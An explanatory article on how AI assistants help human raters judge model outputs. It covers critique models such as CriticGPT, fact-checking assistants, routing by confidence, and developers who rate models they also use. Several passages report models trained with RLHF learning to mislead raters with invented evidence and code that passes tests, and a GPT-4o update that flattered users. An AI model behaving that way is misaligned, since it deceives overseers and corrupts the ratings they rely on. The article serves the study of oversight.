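# AI help for human raters of model outputs, and developers who both build and use the models they evaluate

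## Why human raters need help, and what changes when the developer is also a user

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on people called raters to judge what the models write. Raters may be paid contractors, specialists, or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. As models have taken on longer and more technical work, raters have found it harder to tell good output from bad, and developers have begun to give them help from another model. The same company often makes both models, and its staff may use them every day. How far the ratings can be trusted depends on the quality of the help and on the company's relationship to the model being rated.

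### What raters do and where their ratings go

In the simplest case, a rater grades one output, for instance from 1 to 5. More often, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie. A rater may also apply a rubric, a written set of criteria or categories. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters researched single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and marked each one accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or in no need of a source. Researchers measure how well raters do by comparing their ratings with gold labels, which are answers the researchers treat as correct, usually because careful or expert checkers produced them.

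Many ratings go into training, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue and the model writes two answers. Answer A explains the scattering of light in four plain sentences. Answer B is longer and gets the physics wrong. The rater picks A. The developer then feeds that choice to a reward model, a second model that learns to predict raters' choices by giving every answer a score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

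P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model starts with a score of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the formula gives A a 43% chance of being chosen. The rater chose A, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores reach 0.9 and 0.1, the chance is 69%. After many thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can stand in for the rater. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The physics affects this process only through the rater's choice. If the rater had preferred B for its length, the same arithmetic would have rewarded length. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both can be wrong.

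Ratings also produce public rankings. Visitors to sites such as Arena compare answers from two models, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French site of this kind. Bold type and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning. This is only a correlation, since a careful answer may also be well formatted, but it shows that a vote can be far from a test of accuracy. In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that can search the web, three experts re-judged 100 comparisons and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, where chance would give 50%. Those users also tended to prefer answers with more citations, whether or not the citations supported the text. *SciArena* (2025) found that voters on a similar site for questions about scientific literature preferred citations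 that matched the claims, so the effect of citations depends a good deal on who is voting.

Developers also use ratings to decide on releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests ChatGPT updates. OpenAI runs automatic tests and safety checks, and staff try the update themselves. The company then tries it with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

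### Why unaided rating fails

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) observed in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that training from feedback works only if people can check a model's outputs, but that checking code or a factual claim properly takes a lot of effort and expertise. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, or sometimes amplified oversight.

People without specialist knowledge now often know less than the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception to more than 420 people recruited online. Their majority votes were right on 49.9% of the test questions, while the model GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 44.3% and 68.2%. People did slightly better than the model on only one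 of the eight sets of questions, a deception task (83.3% to 81.7%). These figures measure the problem indirectly, because the participants were mostly answering questions rather than grading answers, and grading is usually easier. But GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025, and the gap between people and the strongest current models is probably wider.

Some ratings carry little information even when the output is short and plain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters who must judge a question of values often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

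Training can make this worse. If a developer rewards a model for winning approval, and raters approve of what looks right, the model may get better at producing outputs that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), now the standard citation for this effect, tested for it with two tasks. In one, a small language model answered a two-choice question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote an argument for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which choice was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

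RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved of their outputs more often. On the reading task, the rate of false approvals (the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as right) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built on votes from Chatbot Arena (Arena's earlier name). On programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The raters were making an effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater would think of.

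How much of this would happen in ordinary training is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to bluff instead. When they retrained with full passages, a newer base model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of the original effect. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy falls did not return. The cuts therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

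Their rerun covered one of the three set-ups and did not include human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because a hurried rater cannot check a long article either. That seems a fair reason to withhold it from the reward model but a weak reason to withhold it from the language model. Human raters in the original study did give false approvals, but the study can no longer support an estimate of how often normal RLHF causes them.

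Other evidence points the same way but doesn't settle how large the effect is. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements more frequent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, in a product with hundreds of millions of users, after training it with a new reward signal from users' thumbs up and down. The updated model flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has had such effects in practice. They treat training on paid raters' judgments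 as a different case, and think the experiments of Wen and colleagues provide little evidence about whether, or how much, models learn to mislead in that case.

### How a model can enter the process

A developer can use a model at several points in an evaluation. As an assistant, the model helps a person judge another model's output, and the person gives the rating. It might write a critique, which states what is wrong with the output, as in the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, or look up evidence, as in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. As an AI rater (many papers say "LLM judge" or "autograder"), the model gives the rating itself. Developers can combine the two, for example by accepting the AI rating where the model is confident and sending the remaining cases to people, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization. A model can also shape the evaluation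 before any rater sees an output, by writing test questions, running the tests and sorting through the results. Anthropic has used its own Claude models for this work.

With an assistant, everything turns on when the rater follows it.

| | Rater follows the assistant | Rater goes against the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant is right** | Correct reliance: the help works | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
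| **Assistant is wrong** | Over-reliance: the rater adopts the error | Correct self-reliance: the rater resists the error |

The table does not show whether a rater who agreed with a wrong assistant would have made the same mistake alone, in which case the assistant did no harm. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records each person's answer before showing the advice, and defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Where nobody recorded a first answer, researchers can compare raters who had the assistant with raters who did not, separately for cases where the assistant was right and where it was wrong. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind explains this method in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*.

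Overall accuracy can hide the harm. Suppose, in an invented case, that raters alone are right 70% of the time and the assistant is right on 80 outputs out of 100. With its help, raters get 90% of those 80 right but only 40% of the other 20. Their total rises from 70 to 80, even though their accuracy on the outputs where the assistant erred falls from 70% to 40%. The developer could have had the same 80 by using the assistant alone. The developer would like complementarity, where people and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

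People working with AI don't usually outperform both people alone and AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (a standardised effect of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (−0.23). The combination beat both where people were stronger than the AI, but did worse than the AI where the AI was stronger, which is increasingly the case for raters. Xu and colleagues saw something similar on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, too small a rise to distinguish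 from chance.

People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they get feedback on its accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and a model that was always right did no better (38%). Raters mostly work without such feedback, since a developer that already had the correct answers would have much less need for raters. People can also trust advice too little. In the question-answering game of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), players missed good advice on 3.9% of opportunities and fell for bad advice on 1.7%.

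### When the developer is builder and user

A builder and user is a developer that makes a model, evaluates it, and also depends on it for its own work, such as writing code, running experiments or assisting raters. This position has three consequences that discussions tend to run together:

- **Dependence:** the measuring tool can share the product's faults, so that the assistant overlooks the very mistakes that the judged model makes.
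- **Information:** insiders see more of the model than anyone else, including its training, its unreleased versions and its failures in daily work.
- **Interest:** the developer gains from a good result both as the seller of the model and as a user who wants to keep working with it.

It helps to distinguish these problems because they call for different remedies. An honest developer can still have a dependence problem. Outside evaluators may have no stake in the result but lack the information they need to evaluate the model well.

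An AI rater can be impartial and still miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reports that nine models' failures on the same 255 puzzles were strongly correlated, and that all nine failed on 17 of them. Yet when the researchers compared AI raters from two model families, they found no tendency to favour models from the raters' own family. Using a competitor's model as the assistant might therefore help less than one would hope.

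The GPT-4o update shows that a company can have a warning and not act on it. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automatic tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the users in the trial liked the new version. OpenAI went with the users and later called that the wrong decision. A version that users like also sells, so the misleading evidence favoured the launch and so did the company's commercial interest. OpenAI did not mention commercial motives in its account, and there is no need to assume any.

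## Model-written critiques

The most direct help an assistant can give is a written critique of the output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. Someone asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT writes a function that checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", which looks right at a glance. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, quotes that line and comments that a file in a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A rater can confirm this in seconds, since the path "/safedir2/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir".

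The procedure is the same for other kinds of output. The assistant, called a critic in this role, receives the question and answer and writes one or more comments, often tied to quoted passages. The rater checks each comment against the output, keeps the valid ones, looks for anything the critic missed, then gives the rating. This can work even for raters who would never have found the flaw themselves, because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it.

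Checking a critique isn't always easy, though. In the same example, CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, and warned of possible vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues count this as an overstatement. On a piece of encryption code, CriticGPT reported at least one bug that did not exist, and a rater who doesn't know the encryption library can't dismiss that report without looking things up. A false critique always takes up the rater's time. If the rater believes it, the ratings also become less accurate, because a sound answer gets a low rating.

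Even true critiques can do harm if they draw attention away from the rest of the output. In the experiment behind *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatic review to start from. The developers considered most of the automatic comments valid, but those who had the automatic review concentrated on the places it flagged and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

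### Critics for summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques at OpenAI in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short story, an encyclopedia entry or a web article. In one story, a quiet king turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. When asked about the setting, the model answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the game.

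The critic learned by imitation. People wrote summaries, then critiques of the model's summaries, and then judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. A single model learned all of these tasks over several rounds, so it could write a summary, critique it, and estimate how helpful each critique would be.

In the main experiment, raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt one with a click. They found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of major flaws found also rose.

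Raters who list more flaws aren't necessarily more accurate. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, which could mean that the critiques were good or that raters were accepting them without much thought. To find out, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters. The writers of these summaries also judged every other criticism that raters made. They accepted 71% of those from assisted raters and 73% of those from unassisted raters, so the share of valid criticisms hardly changed, while their number per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. Those figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

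Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on comparisons of two answers, which matter more for training because they are the usual task in RLHF. They used the combined judgment of five unassisted raters as the gold label. Critiques written by people made a single rater more accurate. Model-written critiques helped raters work faster, but the improvement in accuracy was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped the comparisons because measuring an effect would have taken far more labelling.

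Critiques also help only with flaws the model can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect flaws that they could not explain. They had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, they took the summary that the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, and they took the one whose critique a person judged less severe. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has some information about quality that is missing from its critiques.

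The first method picked better on summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. It picked worse on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries may arise because a model can learn that certain writers make more mistakes, recognise their style, and give their summaries lower scores without having identified any flaw.

McAleese and colleagues studied the same issue in code two years later. They trained classifiers to detect whether someone had planted a bug in a program. Among the tenth of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which models detect more flaws than they describe. A yes-or-no score evidently doesn't fully measure what a model can find, and writing the critique may itself help the model find the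 flaw.

### Critiques of answers about climate

Summaries are not very hard for people to judge, so critiques had limited room to help. In 2023, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues tried critiques on a harder task, described in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2024). Their 32 raters all had degrees in fields related to climate. Each rater scored short answers to climate questions on eight qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and tone, and had to name a specific problem whenever the score was low. GPT-4 wrote a separate critique for each quality. For the qualities that concerned substance, it also had to quote passages from Wikipedia, an early form of the evidence-based help that Google DeepMind tested later.

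The researchers wrote 30 answers, each containing one known problem, to check whether the critiques led raters to real problems. Three raters judged each answer with critiques and three without. At least two of the three raters found the problem in 77% of answers with critiques and 60% without. At least one rater found it in 93% with critiques and 83% without, and all three found it in 43% with critiques and 33% without.

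These differences all favour assistance, but 77% and 60% of 30 answers are 23 and 18, so the main result rests on five answers. Every answer also contained a problem, so the test can't show how often the critiques would have led raters to see problems in a good answer. Bulian and colleagues name this as an unresolved risk. They report that raters who found a critique unhelpful gave the answer a higher score, and take this as a sign that raters did not follow the critiques blindly. It could equally be that raters who already liked an answer found criticism of it unhelpful.

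Bulian and colleagues' most unusual finding is that raters who had seen critiques in earlier studies, but had none this time, reported more problems in GPT-4's answers than raters who had never seen a critique. They reported fewer problems than raters who had critiques in front of them. Bulian and colleagues think that raters learn from the critiques. This is plausible, since a person who has read many comments about missing uncertainty will probably start to look for it.

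However, the groups were made up of different people, and these answers had no gold labels. The experienced raters may have become better at finding problems, or they may just have become harsher. Either way, a developer measuring how much its assistant helps should be careful about whom it uses for the unassisted condition. If those raters have worked with the assistant before, the measured benefit will probably be too small.

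### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Imitating human critiques limits a critic to the kinds of critiques people already write. McAleese and colleagues wanted to train theirs with RLHF instead, by having people compare critiques and rewarding the better ones. But a person who can't judge a program may not be able to judge a critique of it either. The critique might make a claim the person can't verify, or miss a serious bug the person doesn't know about.

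Their solution was to have paid contractors edit a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then describe the bug as though they had found it in a review. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, scoring each from 1 to 7 on whether it included the known bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and CriticGPT was trained against that model. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests, probably because people agreed less about which critiques were better when there was no known bug to look for.

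*EnGRICH* (2026) goes further in using people's reasons as training material. Its method extracts criteria from human critiques and applies them to larger sets of comparisons that record only which answer won. It trains an AI rater that writes a critique before its verdict, with rewards for both the quality of the critique and picking the right answer. This improved results on seven benchmarks.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors OpenAI used for ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. People comparing the critiques preferred the models' to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and a rater had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones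 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT making fewer petty complaints and inventing fewer problems.

The 63% is the better guide to ordinary use, since people had not designed these bugs to be hard. But it leaves out bugs that nobody had noticed, which developers most need help finding. McAleese and colleagues therefore ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with access to the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater judged only 6% of "flawless" answers that badly. The difference is encouraging, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only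 answers that CriticGPT had objected to. Without gold labels, nobody knows how often a false critique persuaded the reviewer.

Longer critiques catch more bugs and also contain more invented ones. CriticGPT uses a search procedure to control this balance:

1. The program forces the critic to begin by quoting some part of the answer, and generates four versions of the comment that follows.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
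3. The program extends each of these by forcing another quotation and comment, again in four versions, and repeats the selection until it has done four rounds.
4. From the 28 critiques generated along the way, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. OpenAI can change the bonus without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best ratings, because finding out would have required collecting a full set of training data at each setting.

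They also tested teams of a contractor and CriticGPT. The contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and much more comprehensive than those of unassisted people. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. For the same number of invented problems, the teams were more comprehensive than CriticGPT at any setting of the bonus, so combining the two helped somewhat, mostly because people filtered the model's comments. Overall, the teams' critiques were preferred to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's were preferred to them 63% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

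McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques make raters more accurate, which the results above don't measure. Contractors saw two programs for a difficult competition problem, one that passed the automatic tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect the test was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many programs to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each program. A current model that can reason at length and run code might well do better.

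Still, both direct tests of critiques on comparisons, this one and the one by Saunders and colleagues, failed to find a clear benefit. The case for using critiques in RLHF assumes that raters who notice more flaws will also choose better. That seems likely in many cases, but McAleese and colleagues point to one way it could fail. A critic may remove some human biases and introduce others, and if all raters use the same critic, they may all make the same mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model will learn consistent ones.

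### Missed flaws and false alarms

A critic's hit rate, or recall, is the share of real flaws that it reports. Its false alarm rate is the share of sound answers in which it reports a flaw. The measure raters notice most is precision, the share of reported flaws that are real.

Suppose a rater has 100 answers to check, of which 20 contain one serious flaw each and 80 are sound, and needs five minutes to check each flaw a critic reports. The invented figures below compare a thorough critic with a cautious one.

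| | Thorough critic | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 25% | 5% |
| Real flaws reported, out of 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Real flaws missed | 5 | 8 |
| False flaws reported, in 80 sound answers | 20 | 4 |
| Precision | 43% | 75% |
| Time spent checking | 175 minutes | 80 minutes |

The thorough critic finds three more flaws than the cautious one, but using it takes the rater an extra 95 minutes. Which critic leads to better ratings depends on how well the rater can reject false reports. We assume for simplicity that the rater recognises every real flaw the critic reports and finds none that the critic misses. A rater who rejects every false report then makes 5 mistakes with the thorough critic and 8 with the cautious one. If the rater believes a quarter of the false reports, the totals are 10 and 9, and if the rater believes half, they are 15 and 10.

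Some evidence suggests that people often fail to object to errors in AI judgments. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI rater's judgments of teaching videos and asked experts to review the judgments. The experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct judgments. Those who didn't object weren't necessarily misled, since the experts had already given their own ratings and changed only 21% of them after seeing a planted error. Raters who read the critique before forming a view may be easier to sway.

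The number of flawed answers matters as much as the quality of the critic. If the model improves until only 4 of the 100 answers are flawed, the thorough critic reports 3 real flaws and 24 false ones, so eight out of nine reports are wrong. Even the cautious critic reports about twice as many false flaws as real ones. A critic that was useful for last year's model can therefore become a nuisance with this year's without getting worse, so it has to improve along with the model it criticises.

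### Code reviewers in daily use

Software companies now use such critics on a very large scale. Programmers submit changes to a shared program as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before the changes go in. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex programming models. CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code, but this newer reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs to test a suspicion. In OpenAI's tests, these abilities led it to catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

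OpenAI runs the reviewer on every internal pull request. When it leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a somewhat lower hit rate in return for higher precision. Their main reason is practical. Programmers can switch a reviewer off, and if it is slow or keeps raising false alarms, they will. A reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. They express the value of a comment as

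P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20, perhaps on an unnecessary change. A comment about a possible bug is then worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that saves 5 minutes would not be worth making even if it were certainly correct, because it would take 10 minutes to check.

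If we apply the same figures to the two invented critics, the thorough one saves 150 minutes over the 100 answers and the cautious one saves 480. But the result depends heavily on how much time catching a bug saves. The thorough critic is better when that is more than 170 minutes, and it would be much better for a bug like a security hole in a payment system.

Putting precision first makes sense for a product but is not obviously right for evaluation, because a paid rater can't simply switch the critic off and the model may learn a bad habit from a flaw that raters miss. Trębacz and colleagues report that for automatic checks during training, where no person has to read the comments, OpenAI prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms. They warn against using the same reviewer for these checks and for the product.

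The 52.7% should also be interpreted carefully, because the share of comments that lead to changes is not the critic's precision. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion, and establishing that the problem is gone. A programmer might make a harmless change just to be done with a comment, or ignore a correct comment because the problem is too small to matter. Still, a useless critic would presumably score much lower.

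Outside data show a similar pattern and are just as hard to interpret. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on 341 public Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The researchers then read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the programmer had accepted the comment but not closed the thread. In 112, the code was that way on purpose, often for reasons the AI reviewer could not see, and in 67 the comment was wrong. These discussions include only comments that got a reply, and about 93% of unresolved comments got none.

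In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described another reviewer that a developer uses on its own code. Several copies of the model look for bugs in parallel, and the system tries to verify each bug before reporting it. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That low rate suggests high precision, but it doesn't count bad comments that engineers ignored without marking. With the extra checking, a review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25. A person still has to approve the change.

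It is less clear whether these tools save people work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied a company where pull requests took longer to close after it adopted an AI reviewer, and human reviewers did not write significantly fewer comments. Programmers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems. That tool and its models are now old, but programmers still report trouble with newer ones. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent complaint was that AI comments were incomplete, which 54% said happened at least half the time.

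Missed flaws are much harder to count than false alarms because somebody has to find them first. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human verdicts on AI raters' criticisms, covers only cases in which an AI rater had reported at least one error. Checking the rest would have meant redoing the whole evaluation by hand. Similarly, OpenAI tested its reviewer's hit rate on bugs that people had already confirmed, so the rate leaves out bugs that both people and the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a comment, but they give no figure.

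They also worry that teams will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Putting precision first makes this mistake more tempting, because people come to trust a reviewer whose comments are rarely wrong and then read too much into the absence of comments. In the invented example, the cautious critic reports nothing on 84 of the 100 answers, and 8 of those 84 contain a serious flaw.

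## Fact-checking assistants: showing evidence or showing a verdict

A critic such as CriticGPT identifies problems in an output for the rater. A fact-checking assistant does more of the rater's work by searching for evidence, assessing it and reaching a verdict. The developer must decide how much of this to show the rater. Raters who see the verdict can simply adopt it, but if they see only the sources, they have to reach a verdict themselves.

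Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of this kind of help at Google DeepMind, all drawn from the same assistant. They also studied which outputs a person should rate, and found that the best form of help depended on which ones that person rated.

### How the assistant checks a sentence

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers dropped a sentence if any of the three thought it contained nothing to check.

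The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on examples of people doing the same job. Its work on a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C would go roughly like this:

1. It splits the sentence into claims, here that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs.
2. It searches the web, and keeps searching until it has something on each claim.
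3. It picks out the useful quotations. One page gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and another gives the content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g.
4. It explains how the quotations bear on each claim and judges the claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

The quotations match the search results word for word, so a rater can trust that the assistant did not invent them. The page they come from may still be unreliable or irrelevant.

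The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. The researchers selected raters for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, and the raters could search the web. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers calls this a sandwich set-up, in which the raters are weaker fact-checkers than the assistant, and the assistant is weaker than the experts who supply the gold labels. The aim is for the raters and the assistant together to match the experts.

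### Deciding which sentences people should rate

The assistant can reach a different verdict each time it runs. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI rating, and its confidence was

confidence = outputs that agree with the most common verdict / all valid outputs

The confidence is 0.91 if 30 of 33 outputs rate a sentence as accurate, and 0.61 if 20 do. With only two possible verdicts, it can hardly fall below 0.5. The measure is useful because it was fairly well calibrated: the AI rating was right more often when its confidence was higher. But it measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake in all 33 outputs gets a confidence of 1.

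The researchers then chose a threshold of 0.62. They kept the AI rating for sentences that scored above it and replaced the AI rating with the majority vote of human raters for the rest. People rated 280 sentences this way, about 15% of the total. The AI rating was right on 60.5% of those 280, while the majority of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. In a later round, raters who saw the assistant's evidence reached 84.5%. The counts below are calculated from these percentages.

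| | Sentences | AI alone | AI and unassisted raters | AI and raters with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Right, confidence 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 | 200 | 237 |
| Right in total | 1,918 | 1,682 | 1,713 | 1,750 |
| Accuracy | | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

Jain and colleagues report 91.3% for the last column, and the small difference comes from rounding. The gain from routing is simply

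share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those sentences)

With unassisted raters, this is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. Raters' accuracy on the other 85% of sentences doesn't matter, so they could improve on an AI that was much more accurate than they were overall. On the full set, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes did better, though the paper's main text gives their accuracy as 80.6% and its appendix gives 84.7%.

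The table also shows that routing missed more than half of the AI's errors. The AI made about 236 errors, of which 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were in sentences with confidence above the threshold, so no person checked them. Even perfect raters would have raised the total only to 93.5%.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to overstate the gain. A range of other thresholds up to about 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky choice, but a developer using the method on new data would probably gain a little less.

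The other reason is that people made the gold labels, and people presumably make more mistakes on the hard sentences that end up below the threshold. If ordinary raters tend to make the same mistakes as trained ones, some of their apparent advantage over the AI comes from agreeing with wrong labels. Routing to unassisted raters fixed a net total of about 31 sentences, whereas if 3% of the gold labels were wrong, that would be 58 sentences. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, so label errors probably don't explain the whole advantage, but it is small enough for them to matter.

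### What raters saw and what it did to them

To compare forms of help, the researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the assistant's output, from search results alone to the full output, including the confidence score. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the assistant's verdict was right.

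| Rater sees | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is worked out from the other figures in its row. (A chart in the paper puts the unassisted group at 69.3%, but the split by case fits 67.3%.)

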